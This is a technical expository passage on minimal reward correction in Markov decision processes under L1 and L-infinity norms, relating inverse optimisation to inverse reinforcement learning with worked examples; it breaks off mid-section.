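# Minimal reward correction in Markov decision processes under the L1 and L-infinity norms

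## The problem and the ideas it rests on

Minimal reward correction is a method for revising a description of what an agent wants. The description is a reward function, a table with one number for the worth of each action in each situation. When the agent acts in a way that would be a mistake if the table were right, the method finds the closest table under which the behaviour is optimal. It belongs to inverse optimisation, the branch of operations research that finds objectives that would justify given decisions. It models behaviour with a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choices whose effects unfold over time. The distance between tables can be measured with the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes, or the L-infinity norm, which is the largest absolute change. Under either norm, the search becomes a linear program, a type of problem that standard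 software solves reliably.

Suppose a person chooses every day between two actions, A and B. The nominal reward, meaning the reward function assumed before observing the person's behaviour, is 1 for A and 0 for B. The person always chooses B. Today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's, so B is optimal exactly when its reward is at least as high as A's. B's nominal reward is 1 lower than A's, and a correction has to close that gap.

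Under the L1 norm, the smallest change that closes the gap has size 1, and it can be divided between the two actions in any way. Raising B to 1 works, and so does lowering A to 0, or lowering A by 0.3 and raising B by 0.7. Under the L-infinity norm, the only smallest change is to lower A to 0.5 and raise B to 0.5, because any other way of closing the gap moves one of the two numbers by more than 0.5.

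Under all of these corrected rewards, A and B are equally good, even though the person has never chosen A. This follows from asking for the smallest change. B counts as optimal once it ties with A, and any further change would only add to the distance. An analyst who wants B to be strictly better has to set a margin by which B must beat A.

### Markov decision processes

In most problems an action also changes what the agent can do next. A Markov decision process consists of finite sets of states and actions, a probability P(s'|s,a) of moving to state s' after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s,a) for each state-action pair, and a probability μ(s) of starting in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so a reward three steps away counts for γ³ times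 the value it would have immediately.

A policy π is a rule that assigns one action π(s) to each state. Its value function is the expected total of discounted rewards from each state onwards:

vπ(s) = E{ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … }, starting at s₀ = s and following π.

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. The value function of an optimal policy satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that the value of a state is the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted expected value of the next state:

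v(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) v(s') }.

With γ = 0.9, always taking A in the daily choice is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 under the nominal reward, and always taking B is worth 0.

The same policy has a second description, in terms of where it spends its time. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times it visits each state-action pair:

d(s,a) = E{ sum over times t of γᵗ × (1 if s_t = s and a_t = a, otherwise 0) }.

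The person who always takes B has d(B) = 10 and d(A) = 0. The entries of any occupancy measure add up to 1/(1 − γ), and the expected total reward of a policy is the sum of r(s,a) d(s,a) over all pairs. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use a different convention, multiplying every occupancy by 1 − γ so that the total is one. This rescales any number computed from visits but doesn't change which policies are optimal.

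### The forward problem as a pair of linear programs

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function of several variables subject to linear equalities and inequalities. The forward problem, which is to find the best behaviour for a known reward, takes this form once the unknowns are occupancies:

maximise Σ_s,a r(s,a) d(s,a)

subject to Σ_a d(s',a) = μ(s') + γ Σ_s,a P(s'|s,a) d(s,a) for every state s', and d(s,a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

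The equality means that the discounted visits to a state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. Using occupancies as the unknowns helps because total reward is linear in them but is not a convex function of the policy's parameters, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. If μ gives every state positive probability, a policy with the largest total reward is optimal from every state. Otherwise, it may not be optimal from states it never reaches, because its actions there do not affect the total.

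Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with one variable for each constraint of the first, and for the programs here the two have the same optimal value. The forward problem has one equality per state, so its dual has one variable per state, v(s):

minimise Σ_s μ(s) v(s)

subject to v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) v(s') for every pair (s,a).

The smallest v that satisfies all the inequalities is the optimal value function, so the dual variables are the states' optimal values. A state's value is the amount by which the best attainable total reward would rise if the state had one more unit of starting probability.

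A short calculation ties the two programs together. Take any d that obeys the conservation law and any v that obeys the inequalities. Multiply each conservation equation by v(s'), add the equations up, and subtract the total reward from both sides. The result is

Σ_s μ(s) v(s) − Σ_s,a r(s,a) d(s,a) = Σ_s,a d(s,a) × { v(s) − r(s,a) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) v(s') }.

Each term on the right is the number of visits to a pair times that pair's slack, which is the difference between the two sides of its inequality. Neither factor can be negative, so d and v are both optimal exactly when every product is zero, which means that every pair the policy visits has zero slack. This condition is called complementary slackness. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) proves the identity for processes that end after a fixed number of steps, and the same cancellation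 proves it for the discounted case.

Under the nominal reward, the daily choice gives the inequalities v ≥ 1 + 0.9v and v ≥ 0 + 0.9v, and the smallest v that satisfies both is 10. The slack at B is then 10 − 0 − 9 = 1. The person's discounted number of visits to B is 10, and multiplying it by the slack gives 10, the discounted reward the person forgoes by never taking A. When both rewards are 0.5, v is 5, the slack at B is zero, and the person forgoes nothing.

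### The inverse problem

The inverse problem swaps what is given and what is sought. The analyst has the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the discount, a nominal reward r0, and an observed policy π_obs, which is the rule that the behaviour is taken to follow. A state together with the action that the observed policy takes there is an observed pair; every other pair is unobserved. The unknown is the corrected reward r':

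minimise the distance from r0 to r', subject to π_obs being optimal under r'.

The correction is the difference r' − r0, one number for each state-action pair. Its L1 norm is Σ_s,a |r'(s,a) − r0(s,a)|, and its L-infinity norm is the maximum of |r'(s,a) − r0(s,a)| over all pairs.

The optimality constraint contains a maximisation, which duality can remove. In the formulation of Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in their survey *Inverse Optimization*, the analyst searches for r' and a value function v together, and complementary slackness turns optimality into linear conditions on the two. The absolute values in the objective can also be made linear. For the L1 norm, Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, write each change as an increase minus a decrease, both non-negative, and minimise the sum of all the increases and decreases. For the L-infinity norm, one extra variable bounds the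 size of every change, and the analyst minimises that variable. Both problems are therefore linear programs.

A solution always exists, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. At worst, the analyst could replace r0 with zero, so the minimal correction is never larger than r0.

Geometry explains why the two norms behaved differently in the daily choice. Ahuja and Orlin (1998), in *Inverse Optimization, Part I*, describe the inverse problem as finding the smallest distance between a point and a polyhedron, the flat-sided region of all objectives that make the observed solution optimal. With the reward of A on the horizontal axis and the reward of B on the vertical axis, the nominal reward is the point (1, 0), and the rewards that make B optimal lie on or above the diagonal. All points within a given L1 distance of (1, 0) form a diamond. As the diamond grows, it first meets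 the diagonal along an entire side, from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and every point on that side is a smallest correction. Under the L-infinity norm the shape is a square, which first meets the diagonal at a corner, (0.5, 0.5), so that point is the only smallest correction.

### Roads, earthquakes and tolls

The problem first arose on networks. Burton and Toint (1992), in *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem*, begin with road planners who have an estimate of the cost of each road. Drivers weigh time, distance and money in their own way, so some of the routes they take are not shortest under the planners' estimates. Burton and Toint change the estimated costs as little as possible so that the observed routes become shortest. Their second example comes from seismology. The network is a zone of the earth cut into cells, and the times seismic waves take to pass from one cell to the next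 replace the road costs. Seismologists correct these times using prior geological knowledge and the arrival times of waves at surface stations, assuming that waves take the quickest path.

Burton and Toint's problem is minimal reward correction with deterministic moves, no discount, and costs in place of rewards. They measured distance by least squares, which leads to a quadratic program, and named the L1 and L-infinity norms as attractive alternatives for later work. Their formulation compares each observed route with every competing route, and the number of competing routes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Using value functions avoids this enumeration. For example, a process with 10 states and 4 actions in each state has 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, more than a million, but only 40 state-action pairs and therefore 40 inequalities in the dual.

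Heuberger's 2004 survey, *Inverse Combinatorial Optimization*, credits Zhang and Liu (1996) with the next step, from paths to linear programs in general. They used a linear program's optimality conditions to adjust its costs so that a known feasible solution became optimal. They added the L-infinity norm in *A further study on inverse linear programming problems* (1999). Ahuja and Orlin then treated both norms together, with weights on the individual changes. They also proved, under mild conditions, that if a problem with linear costs can be solved in polynomial time, so can its inverse under either norm. Linearity matters for this result, since Heuberger reports a facility-location problem, with an objective of a different form, that is easy to solve but NP-hard to invert.

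Ahuja and Orlin also illustrate the difference between the two norms with road tolls. When drivers each pick the best route for themselves, the total travel cost can be higher than necessary. A planner can set tolls that lead the same drivers to the efficient traffic pattern. Minimizing the total toll is an inverse problem under the L1 norm, while minimizing the highest toll on any one road is an inverse problem under the L-infinity norm.

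A small case with fixed travel costs shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that two unwanted routes have two roads each and share one of them, and that each route must become dearer by 6 before drivers will leave it. The smallest total is a toll of 6 on the shared road and nothing elsewhere, because that one toll deters the users of both routes. The smallest maximum is a toll of 3 on each of the three roads. The total is then 9, half as much again, but no road carries more than 3. (These totals add up the posted tolls road by road. They are not the revenue, which would also depend on how many people drive.)

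For tolls, the planner's aims determine the choice of norm, but reward correction usually lacks that guidance because nobody pays the correction. Chan and colleagues distinguish design problems, where someone sets prices or incentives, from estimation problems, where the aim is to learn the parameters behind a decision, and they treat the nominal value as a prior belief or estimate. Choosing a norm in an estimation problem therefore means assuming how that belief is likely to be wrong. The L1 norm suits someone who expects the nominal reward to be right in most places and possibly far off in a few, while the L-infinity norm suits someone who expects small errors everywhere. The observed policy is optimal under both corrected rewards, so the behaviour alone is not enough to choose between the norms.

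### Inverse reinforcement learning, which has no nominal reward

Computer scientists have studied a closely related problem. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) sought to recover an agent's reward function from its optimal behaviour, and they characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Because they had no nominal reward to start from, they faced a problem they call degeneracy, in which the set is large and some of its rewards are useless. Any constant reward, including zero, always belongs to the set because it makes every policy optimal.

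Ng and Russell therefore needed another rule for picking one reward out of the set. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate their rule in a form that off-the-shelf software accepts. The reward r(s) depends on the state alone. Write P_obs for the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy and P_a for the matrix under some other action a. The value function of the observed policy is then (I − γP_obs)⁻¹ r, where I is the identity matrix, and the policy is optimal when

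(P_obs − P_a)(I − γP_obs)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every other action a.

In words, the observed action must lead to next states at least as valuable, on average, as those that any alternative leads to. Among the rewards that pass this test, the program maximises

(sum over states of the lead in expected next value over the best alternative) − λ Σ_s |r(s)|,

with every |r(s)| held below a bound r_max. The first term favours rewards that clearly separate the observed policy from its competitors. The second is a penalty on the size of the reward, and as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, it pushes towards rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. The bound has to be there because doubling the reward doubles the lead, so that with a small λ the objective could grow forever.

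Zhu and colleagues tested the restated program on a 16-by-16 grid in which every move had a 10 per cent chance of going in a random direction. With λ = 2 and r_max = 100, the recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, and its optimal policy agreed with the true optimal policy in 94 per cent of states. The solver took 1.65 seconds. This is a single demonstration with one setting of λ. The setting matters because the best reward is zero everywhere once λ reaches a critical value, which the paper derives.

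If the rewards in the daily choice attach to actions and Ng and Russell's rule applies to them unchanged, the program maximises r(B) − r(A) − λ(|r(A)| + |r(B)|). For any λ below 1, the solution is r_max for B and −r_max for A, and for any λ above 1 it is zero for both. The person's choice of B fixes the direction of the preference, and the analyst's choices of λ and r_max fix everything else. Minimal reward correction keeps the scale of the nominal reward but leaves A and B tied.

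The penalty term is the L1 distance from the all-zero reward. Minimal reward correction with r0 = 0 would simply return zero, since zero already makes the behaviour optimal, which is why Ng and Russell also needed the lead over the alternatives. The ambiguity remains in recent work. Kim and colleagues rule out the all-zero reward by requiring rewards to be non-negative and sum to one, but they must still deal with the reward that is equal for every pair, which does not distinguish between behaviours.

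According to Chan and colleagues, inverse reinforcement learning and inverse optimisation have developed in parallel with little exchange between them. Erkin, Bailey and colleagues (2010) brought the nominal value used in inverse optimisation into Markov decision processes through a medical application. Their paper, *Eliciting Patients' Revealed Preferences*, presented the inverse Markov decision process as a new technique and applied it to a patient's decision about when to accept a liver from a living donor. Their nominal reward was expected days of life, unadjusted for quality of life. They then perturbed these numbers, within constraints, until the patient's actual timing became optimal, and interpreted the results as how much that patient valued a day in each state of health.

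## Which rewards make the observed behaviour optimal

Finding the closest reward requires knowing which rewards are admissible, meaning that the observed policy is optimal under them. In the daily choice between A and B, a reward was admissible if it made B worth at least as much as A. When an action also changes what the agent can do next, its value depends on rewards in later states too, so the admissible rewards are harder to identify.

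### The fork

The fork is a small example with three states. The agent starts in state D, where it can go left to state L or right to state R. Both L and R are absorbing, so the agent stays there forever and collects the same reward at every step. The discount is 0.9. The nominal reward is 1 for each step in L and 0 for everything else, and the observed action is "right".

The reward function has four entries: r(D,left), r(D,right), and the rewards per step of staying in L and in R, written r(L) and r(R). Counted from arrival, an endless stay in L is worth 10 r(L), just as always taking A was worth 10 in the daily choice. The agent arrives one step after it chooses, so at D the stay is worth 0.9 × 10 r(L) = 9 r(L). The same goes for R. Going right is therefore optimal under a corrected reward r' exactly when

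r'(D,right) + 9 r'(R) ≥ r'(D,left) + 9 r'(L).

This is the fork's only constraint. Under the nominal reward, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is 9, so the nominal reward violates the constraint by 9. Every correction has to remove this violation, and which correction is smallest depends on the norm.

### Conditions on a value function

In a larger process, nobody would want to work out the worth of every course of action by hand. The linear programs of the previous section offer a shortcut. A reward r' is admissible exactly when there is some value function v for which

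r'(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) v(s') − v(s) = 0 for every observed pair, and

r'(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) v(s') − v(s) ≤ 0 for every other pair.

The expression on the left is the Bellman residual of v, computed with r'. It is the slack from the previous section with its sign reversed. If the residual is positive, taking action a now and then receiving the value v gives for the next state is worth more than v(s).

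The conditions come from complementary slackness, which requires visits times slack to be zero for every state-action pair. Assuming for now that the process can start in any state, the observed policy visits every observed pair and no others, so the slack must be zero on the observed pairs and need only be non-negative elsewhere. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) carries out this step for costs instead of rewards, which flips the signs. It also covers behaviour that mixes several actions in one state, where the equality applies to each action in the mix.

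The result can also be checked without linear programming. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves that, for a fixed policy, the equation "value equals immediate reward plus discounted next value" has exactly one solution. By the equalities, v must therefore be the value function of the observed policy under r'. The inequalities then mean that the agent gains nothing by deviating for one step and then returning to the observed policy. Applying them again at the next state rules out a gain from two steps of deviation, then three, and so on. Whatever a longer deviation could still add shrinks towards zero because of the discount.

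In the fork, the equalities give v(L) = 10 r'(L), v(R) = 10 r'(R) and v(D) = r'(D,right) + 9 r'(R). The only unobserved pair is (D,left), and its inequality is the constraint found above. In general, once the equalities fix v, one inequality remains for each unobserved pair, so a process with 10 states and 4 actions has 30 inequalities.

Chan and colleagues put these conditions directly into the inverse problem:

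minimise the distance from r0 to r', over r' and v together,

subject to v(s) ≥ r'(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) v(s') for every pair,

v(s) = r'(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) v(s') for every observed pair,

and r' belonging to whatever family of rewards the analyst permits.

The constraints are linear because the discount and the transition probabilities are known numbers, and the unknowns r' and v are never multiplied together. Anyone working from the survey should copy the program rather than the admissible set displayed just before it, which omits the discount factor from both lines. The omission matters because, without the discount, the equality for staying in R would be v(R) = r'(R) + v(R), which forces r'(R) to be zero.

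Numerical solvers satisfy constraints only up to a tolerance. Kamoutsi and colleagues show that if each inequality fails by at most ε, and the visit-weighted sum of the slacks on the observed pairs is at most ε, then the observed policy falls short of the optimum by at most ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.9, this bound is 11ε.

### The correction for a given value function

The program has one unknown for each pair and one for each state, but the unknown rewards can be eliminated. Write δ(s,a) for the residual computed with the nominal reward:

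δ(s,a) = r0(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) v(s') − v(s).

Adding a correction to the reward of a pair adds the same amount to its residual. Once v is fixed, each pair can therefore be treated separately:

- An observed pair must end with a residual of zero, so its reward has to change by −δ(s,a), upwards or downwards.
- An unobserved pair must end with a residual of at most zero. If δ(s,a) is positive, its reward has to fall by at least δ(s,a). If not, it can stay as it is.

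Ahuja and Orlin derived this rule for general linear programs. In place of the residual, they use the reduced cost, which is a variable's cost minus the part that the dual variables account for. If a variable is at its lower bound of zero in the observed solution, its cost changes only when its reduced cost is negative, and then it rises only enough to make the reduced cost zero. If a variable is strictly between its bounds, its reduced cost must become zero whether it was positive or negative. In a Markov decision process, the variables are visits to state-action pairs, so unobserved pairs are at the lower bound and observed pairs are above it.

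What remains is a search over v. The L1 size of the correction is

Σ over observed pairs of |δ(s,a)| + Σ over unobserved pairs of max{δ(s,a), 0},

and the L-infinity size is the largest single term in these sums. For a process with 10 states and 4 actions, the search has 10 unknowns, compared with 50 in the full program. Both sizes are convex functions of v, so a search that can find no improvement nearby has found the best value there is.

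Since v becomes the observed policy's value function under the corrected reward, choosing v amounts to deciding what each state is worth to the agent. Three choices for the fork lead to three quite different explanations of why the agent went right:

| v(D) | v(L) | v(R) | Non-zero residual | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 at (D,left) | lower r(D,left) by 9 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | −9 at (D,right) | raise r(D,right) by 9 |
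| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 at L | lower r(L) by 1 |

The first row uses the observed policy's value function under the nominal reward. L is still worth 10, so going there must carry a penalty of 9. The second row uses the optimal value function under the nominal reward, and going right must carry a bonus of 9. The third row, in which L is worth nothing to the agent, needs a correction only one ninth as large. Standard software computes the first two value functions, and both give admissible rewards, but finding the smallest correction requires a search over value functions.

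The same conditions can be solved for the reward itself:

r'(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) v(s') − A(s,a),

where A(s,a) is zero on observed pairs and any non-negative number on the others. Kamoutsi and colleagues recover this formula from their conditions and credit it to Metelli and colleagues (2021). The analyst can build every admissible reward by picking one number per state and one penalty per unobserved pair. The part that depends on v is an instance of potential shaping, which never affects which policies are optimal, so the penalties alone make the observed policy better than its competitors. If every penalty is strictly positive, the observed policy is the only optimal one, as Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state for processes of fixed length. If some are zero, there are ties.

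### Comparing with every competing policy

There is a more direct way to describe the admissible rewards. A policy's total reward is the sum of reward times visits over all pairs, so the observed policy is optimal when no competitor has a larger sum. Write d_obs for the occupancy measure of the observed policy and d for that of a competing policy. A reward is admissible exactly when, for every competing policy,

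Σ_s,a { d_obs(s,a) − d(s,a) } r'(s,a) ≥ 0.

The term in braces is the visit difference. In the fork, the agent that goes right has a discounted visit count of 1 at (D,right) and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 at R. The competitor that goes left has a count of 1 at (D,left) and 9 at L. The coefficients in the fork's constraint are the visit differences: +1 at (D,right), +9 at R, −1 at (D,left) and −9 at L.

The two descriptions agree because of the identity in the previous section. For any v, a policy's total reward equals the starting value Σ_s μ(s) v(s) plus the sum, over all pairs, of its visits times the residuals. If v meets the residual conditions, the residuals are zero on every pair the observed policy visits, so they add nothing to its total, and they cannot increase the total of any other policy. The observed policy is therefore optimal. Conversely, if the observed policy is optimal, duality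 guarantees that a suitable v exists. Kim and colleagues give both forms. They describe the admissible rewards geometrically as the normal cone of the set of occupancy measures at d_obs, meaning all the linear objectives for which d_obs is a best point of that set.

It is enough to compare the observed behaviour with policies that always take the same action in the same state. Grand-Clément shows that the corners of the set of occupancy measures correspond to such policies, and a linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. There are still exponentially many such policies, so the residual form is better for computation.

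The competing-policy form is better for seeing what a change in reward accomplishes. Since r' is the nominal reward plus the correction, each constraint can be rewritten as

Σ_s,a { d_obs(s,a) − d(s,a) } × { r'(s,a) − r0(s,a) } ≥ the competitor's lead under r0.

The visit difference at a pair is how much the gap narrows when that pair's reward rises by 1. In the fork, the gap narrows by 9 for R but only by 1 for (D,right). If both policies visit a pair equally often, changing its reward leaves the gap unchanged. The observed policy never visits an unobserved pair, so the visit difference there cannot be positive, and the pair's reward never has to rise.

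### The shape of the admissible set

The admissible rewards form a convex cone. If r' is admissible with value function v, then cr' is admissible with value function cv for any c ≥ 0. The sum of two admissible rewards is also admissible, and its value function is the sum of theirs. The set includes its boundary, where the observed policy ties with another policy, so a closest admissible reward always exists. Kamoutsi and colleagues prove that the set is a closed convex cone even when states and actions are continuous.

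Because the set is a cone, behaviour does not determine the scale of the reward, and doubling every nominal reward doubles the smallest correction. Adding the same constant to every nominal reward does not change the correction, because the entries of a visit difference sum to zero.

The set is never empty because it contains the zero reward, as shown earlier. It also contains rewards that make some policies better than others. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, give the simplest example, a reward of 0 for every observed pair and −1 for every other pair. With v = 0 everywhere, the residuals are 0 and −1, so the conditions hold and the observed policy is strictly better than any policy that ever acts differently.

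But this reward requires a separate value for each state-action pair, and many applications only allow rewards that are a weighted sum of a few features, such as speed or distance. The set of admissible rewards of this form can be very small. Suppose that the fork had a third branch, leading to an absorbing state with a nominal reward of −1 per step, and that the analyst could only multiply the whole nominal reward by a number θ. Going right gives a reward of 0 whatever θ is. A positive θ makes L better than R, and a negative θ makes the third state better than R, so only θ = 0 is admissible. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces* (2024) states that, in general, the admissible set contains only the zero reward if no hyperplane separates the features of the observed behaviour from those of the alternatives.

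In that situation, minimal correction would cancel the nominal reward entirely, which suggests that the features are wrong or that the behaviour is not optimal for any purpose they can express. One alternative is to stop requiring the demonstrated policy to be exactly optimal. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) keeps the equalities that evaluate this policy and relaxes the inequalities with a non-negative slack variable for each pair.

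### States the behaviour never reaches

So far the process could start in any state, and the observed policy included an action for every state. Observed behaviour usually covers only some states. For example, an agent that starts at D and goes right never shows what it would do in L. This doesn't matter in the fork because L has only one action, but in general the analyst has to decide what to require in states where the agent's choice is not observed.

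If the behaviour only has to be optimal from where it actually starts, complementary slackness requires the product of visits and slack to be zero for each state-action pair. In a state the behaviour never visits, the product is zero whatever the slack, so the condition does not restrict the action there, as Guo and Laurière (2026) point out in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*. The analyst can therefore drop the equality for that state, keep the inequalities, and treat every pair in it as unobserved. Rewards there may have to fall but never have to rise.

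The remaining inequalities are still needed because they keep v(s) at least as high as the best total reward the agent could collect from state s onwards. Without them, an analyst could set v(L) to zero, leave r(L) at 1, and wrongly conclude that going right was optimal.

Requiring optimality in every state is stricter than requiring it only from the start. Grand-Clément calls the stricter requirement uniform optimality and compares it to subgame perfect equilibrium in game theory, where players must have good plans even for parts of the game they never reach. The survey's program includes this requirement, since it has an equality for every state. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, note that earlier definitions of the set of compatible rewards also needed the expert's policy in every state, and they instead define the set by total reward from the start. Their 2024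 paper showed that the stricter set lies inside the looser one, and that the two coincide when the behaviour reaches every state. The smallest correction under the looser requirement is therefore never larger than under the stricter one.

The smallest correction that explains the behaviour can be much smaller than the one the program reports. Suppose that, in a variant of the fork, the agent goes left, which is optimal under the nominal reward, and R has a second action that also stays in R but gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The program requires an observed action in R, which the agent has never visited. If the analyst enters the original action, which gives a reward of 0, the program reports a correction with an L1 size of 0.5, even though the agent made no mistake. Imposing only the inequalities in R correctly gives no correction. The program should therefore impose equalities only in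 states where the agent's behaviour was observed.

Some information about paths not taken is still needed. The inequality for going left at D depends on where "left" leads, which can't be learned by observing an agent that always goes right. For data collected in advance, Lazzati and colleagues conclude that the admissible set cannot be learned unless the data cover every state and action, because the transition probabilities of untried actions remain unknown however many observations there are.

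## The cheapest correction under the L1 norm

The smallest L1 correction comes from the value function v that minimises the total found in the previous section: |δ(s,a)| for every observed pair plus max{δ(s,a), 0} for every unobserved pair. To write this as a linear program, let u(s,a) be the size of the change at each pair:

minimise Σ_s,a u(s,a), over u and v together,

subject to u(s,a) ≥ δ(s,a) and u(s,a) ≥ −δ(s,a) for every observed pair,

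u(s,a) ≥ δ(s,a) and u(s,a) ≥ 0 for every unobserved pair.

Each residual is a linear function of v, so all the constraints are linear. At the solution, every u(s,a) equals the larger of its two lower bounds, because any excess would increase the total. A process with 10 states and 4 actions gives 50 unknowns and 80 inequalities, which modern software can easily solve.

Ahuja and Orlin derive the same program by writing each change as an increase minus a decrease. The two are never both positive in an optimal solution, since shrinking both by the same amount would leave the net change the same and reduce the total. The sign of the residual then determines whether a reward falls, rises or stays the same, by the rule in the previous section.

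Their version also covers variables at an upper limit, whose cost has to change only if the reduced cost is positive, meaning that the cost is too high for the variable to stay at that limit. Visits have no upper limit in a Markov decision process, so there are no such variables here. They do appear in shortest-path problems, where a route can use each road at most once.

*Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (Junca and Leiva, 2025) studies the same inverse problem with costs instead of rewards. It leaves the measure of closeness open and uses a prior belief about the costs to guide it. It also gives every state a positive starting probability, so the observed policy visits every state and each observed pair needs an equality.

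### The dual problem

The dual of this program explains where the changes fall. For any number x, |x| is the largest value of yx when y lies between −1 and 1, and max{x, 0} is the largest value of yx when y lies between 0 and 1. The L1 size of the correction for a given v is therefore the largest value of

Σ_s,a y(s,a) δ(s,a),

where y(s,a) lies between −1 and 1 on observed pairs and between 0 and 1 on unobserved pairs. Linear programming duality allows the minimisation over v and the maximisation over y to change places. In the sum, each v(s') is multiplied by

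γ Σ_s,a P(s'|s,a) y(s,a) − Σ_a y(s',a).

If this coefficient were not zero, some choice of v(s') would drive the sum down without limit. It must therefore be zero for every state, which removes v from the problem and leaves only the nominal rewards:

maximise Σ_s,a r0(s,a) y(s,a)

subject to Σ_a y(s',a) = γ Σ_s,a P(s'|s,a) y(s,a) for every state s',

−1 ≤ y(s,a) ≤ 1 for every observed pair, and 0 ≤ y(s,a) ≤ 1 for every unobserved pair.

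The equation is the conservation law for occupancy measures without the starting probabilities. These are the same for every policy, so they cancel when one occupancy measure is subtracted from another. A feasible y is therefore a change in occupancy from the observed policy towards a competing one. It cannot reduce visits to unobserved pairs, because the observed policy never visits them. The dual problem is to find the change that gains the most nominal reward without altering any pair's visits by more than 1.

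Ahuja and Orlin state the dual in two forms, one for the change and one for the solution after the change. The second form is easier to picture if the process starts once in every state, a convention that *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes* (2012) uses to count visits. Every observed state-action pair then has at least one visit, so subtracting up to one cannot make its count negative. The dual becomes the forward problem of finding the most rewarding occupancy measure, with the extra restriction that every entry must be within 1 of the observed one.

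In the fork, with one start each in D, L and R, the observed policy makes 1 visit to (D,right), 10 to L and 19 to R. Its nominal reward is 10, all from the start in L. A policy that goes left from D one time in nine makes 11 visits to L and 18 to R. Its nominal reward is 11, and no visit count differs from the observed policy's by more than 1. The gain of 1 equals the L1 norm of the smallest correction.

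A feasible y also proves that no smaller correction exists. Under an admissible reward r', no competitor does better than the observed policy, so Σ y(s,a) r'(s,a) cannot be positive. Subtracting this from the gain under the nominal reward gives

Σ_s,a y(s,a) { r0(s,a) − r'(s,a) } ≥ Σ_s,a y(s,a) r0(s,a).

Every entry of y has absolute value at most 1, so the left-hand side is at most the L1 norm of the correction. If an analyst reports the matching y along with a correction, anyone can confirm with a few multiplications that no smaller correction would work.

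The dual leads to a compact formula. Take any competing policy, subtract the observed occupancy measure from its own, and divide by the largest entry in absolute size. The result is a feasible y. When the process can start in any state, every useful y arises this way, so

smallest L1 size = the maximum, over competing policies, of (lead under r0) / (largest visit difference in absolute size).

In the fork, counting from D, the competitor's lead is 9 and the largest visit difference is 9.

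The maximum must include policies that choose at random. Suppose that a draw assigns a person for life to one of two daily choices, the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. In both, A has a nominal reward of 1 and B has 0, but the person would take B. Each choice needs its own change of size 1, so the smallest total change is 2. A competitor that always takes A has a lead of 10 and a largest visit difference of 9, so its ratio is only about 1.1. A competitor that always takes A in the second choice, but takes it with probability one ninth in the first, has a lead of 2 and a largest visit difference of 1. Its ratio is 2, which equals the smallest total change.

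### Why few rewards change

With a single competitor, the smallest correction under the L1 norm changes only the pair with the largest visit difference, or divides the change among several pairs that tie for largest. The correction has to close a gap, and raising or lowering a pair's reward by 1 narrows that gap by the pair's visit difference. Shifting some of the change from a pair with a visit difference of 2 to one with a visit difference of 5 therefore closes more of the gap for the same total change.

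With many competitors, complementary slackness gives the corresponding rule. If y solves the dual, any smallest correction lowers rewards only where y(s,a) = 1 and raises them only where y(s,a) = −1. Pairs with −1 < y(s,a) < 1 keep their nominal rewards.

There is also a bound on the number of changes. The L1 size, as a function of v, consists of flat pieces that meet where some residual is zero. A function of this kind has a minimum at a corner, and a corner in as many dimensions as there are states requires at least that many zero residuals. A pair with a zero residual needs no change. If the policy is observed in every state, there is therefore a smallest correction that changes at most

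(number of state-action pairs) − (number of states)

rewards. A similar fact is familiar from statistics: when an analyst fits a line by minimising the sum of absolute errors, some best line passes through at least two of the data points, because a line has two unknowns.

For the fork, the bound is 4 − 3 = 1. It is also exact for a collection of separate daily choices, each with two actions and a mistake, since every mistake needs its own change. With more actions, the bound is often loose. For 10 states and 4 actions, it is 30 changes out of 40 rewards. Suppose that in a single daily choice the person takes B, worth 0, over three alternatives worth 1, 0.8 and 0.3. Lowering the three alternatives to 0 is a total change of 2.1. Raising B to 1 is a total change of 1, which is the minimum, and it alters only one reward, while the bound is three.

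The count applies to corners only. When several corrections tie, the points between the corners cost the same and may change more rewards. The simplex method returns a corner, whereas an interior-point method can stop in the middle of the tied set, so two solvers given the same fork may report different numbers of changes. (Rules for breaking such ties belong with the choice of weights.)

The L1 penalty that Zhu and colleagues use favours rewards that are zero in most states, whereas minimal correction favours leaving the reward unchanged for most state-action pairs, even if the corrected reward is non-zero everywhere.

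### The smallest corrections of the fork

Written out for the fork, the L1 size is

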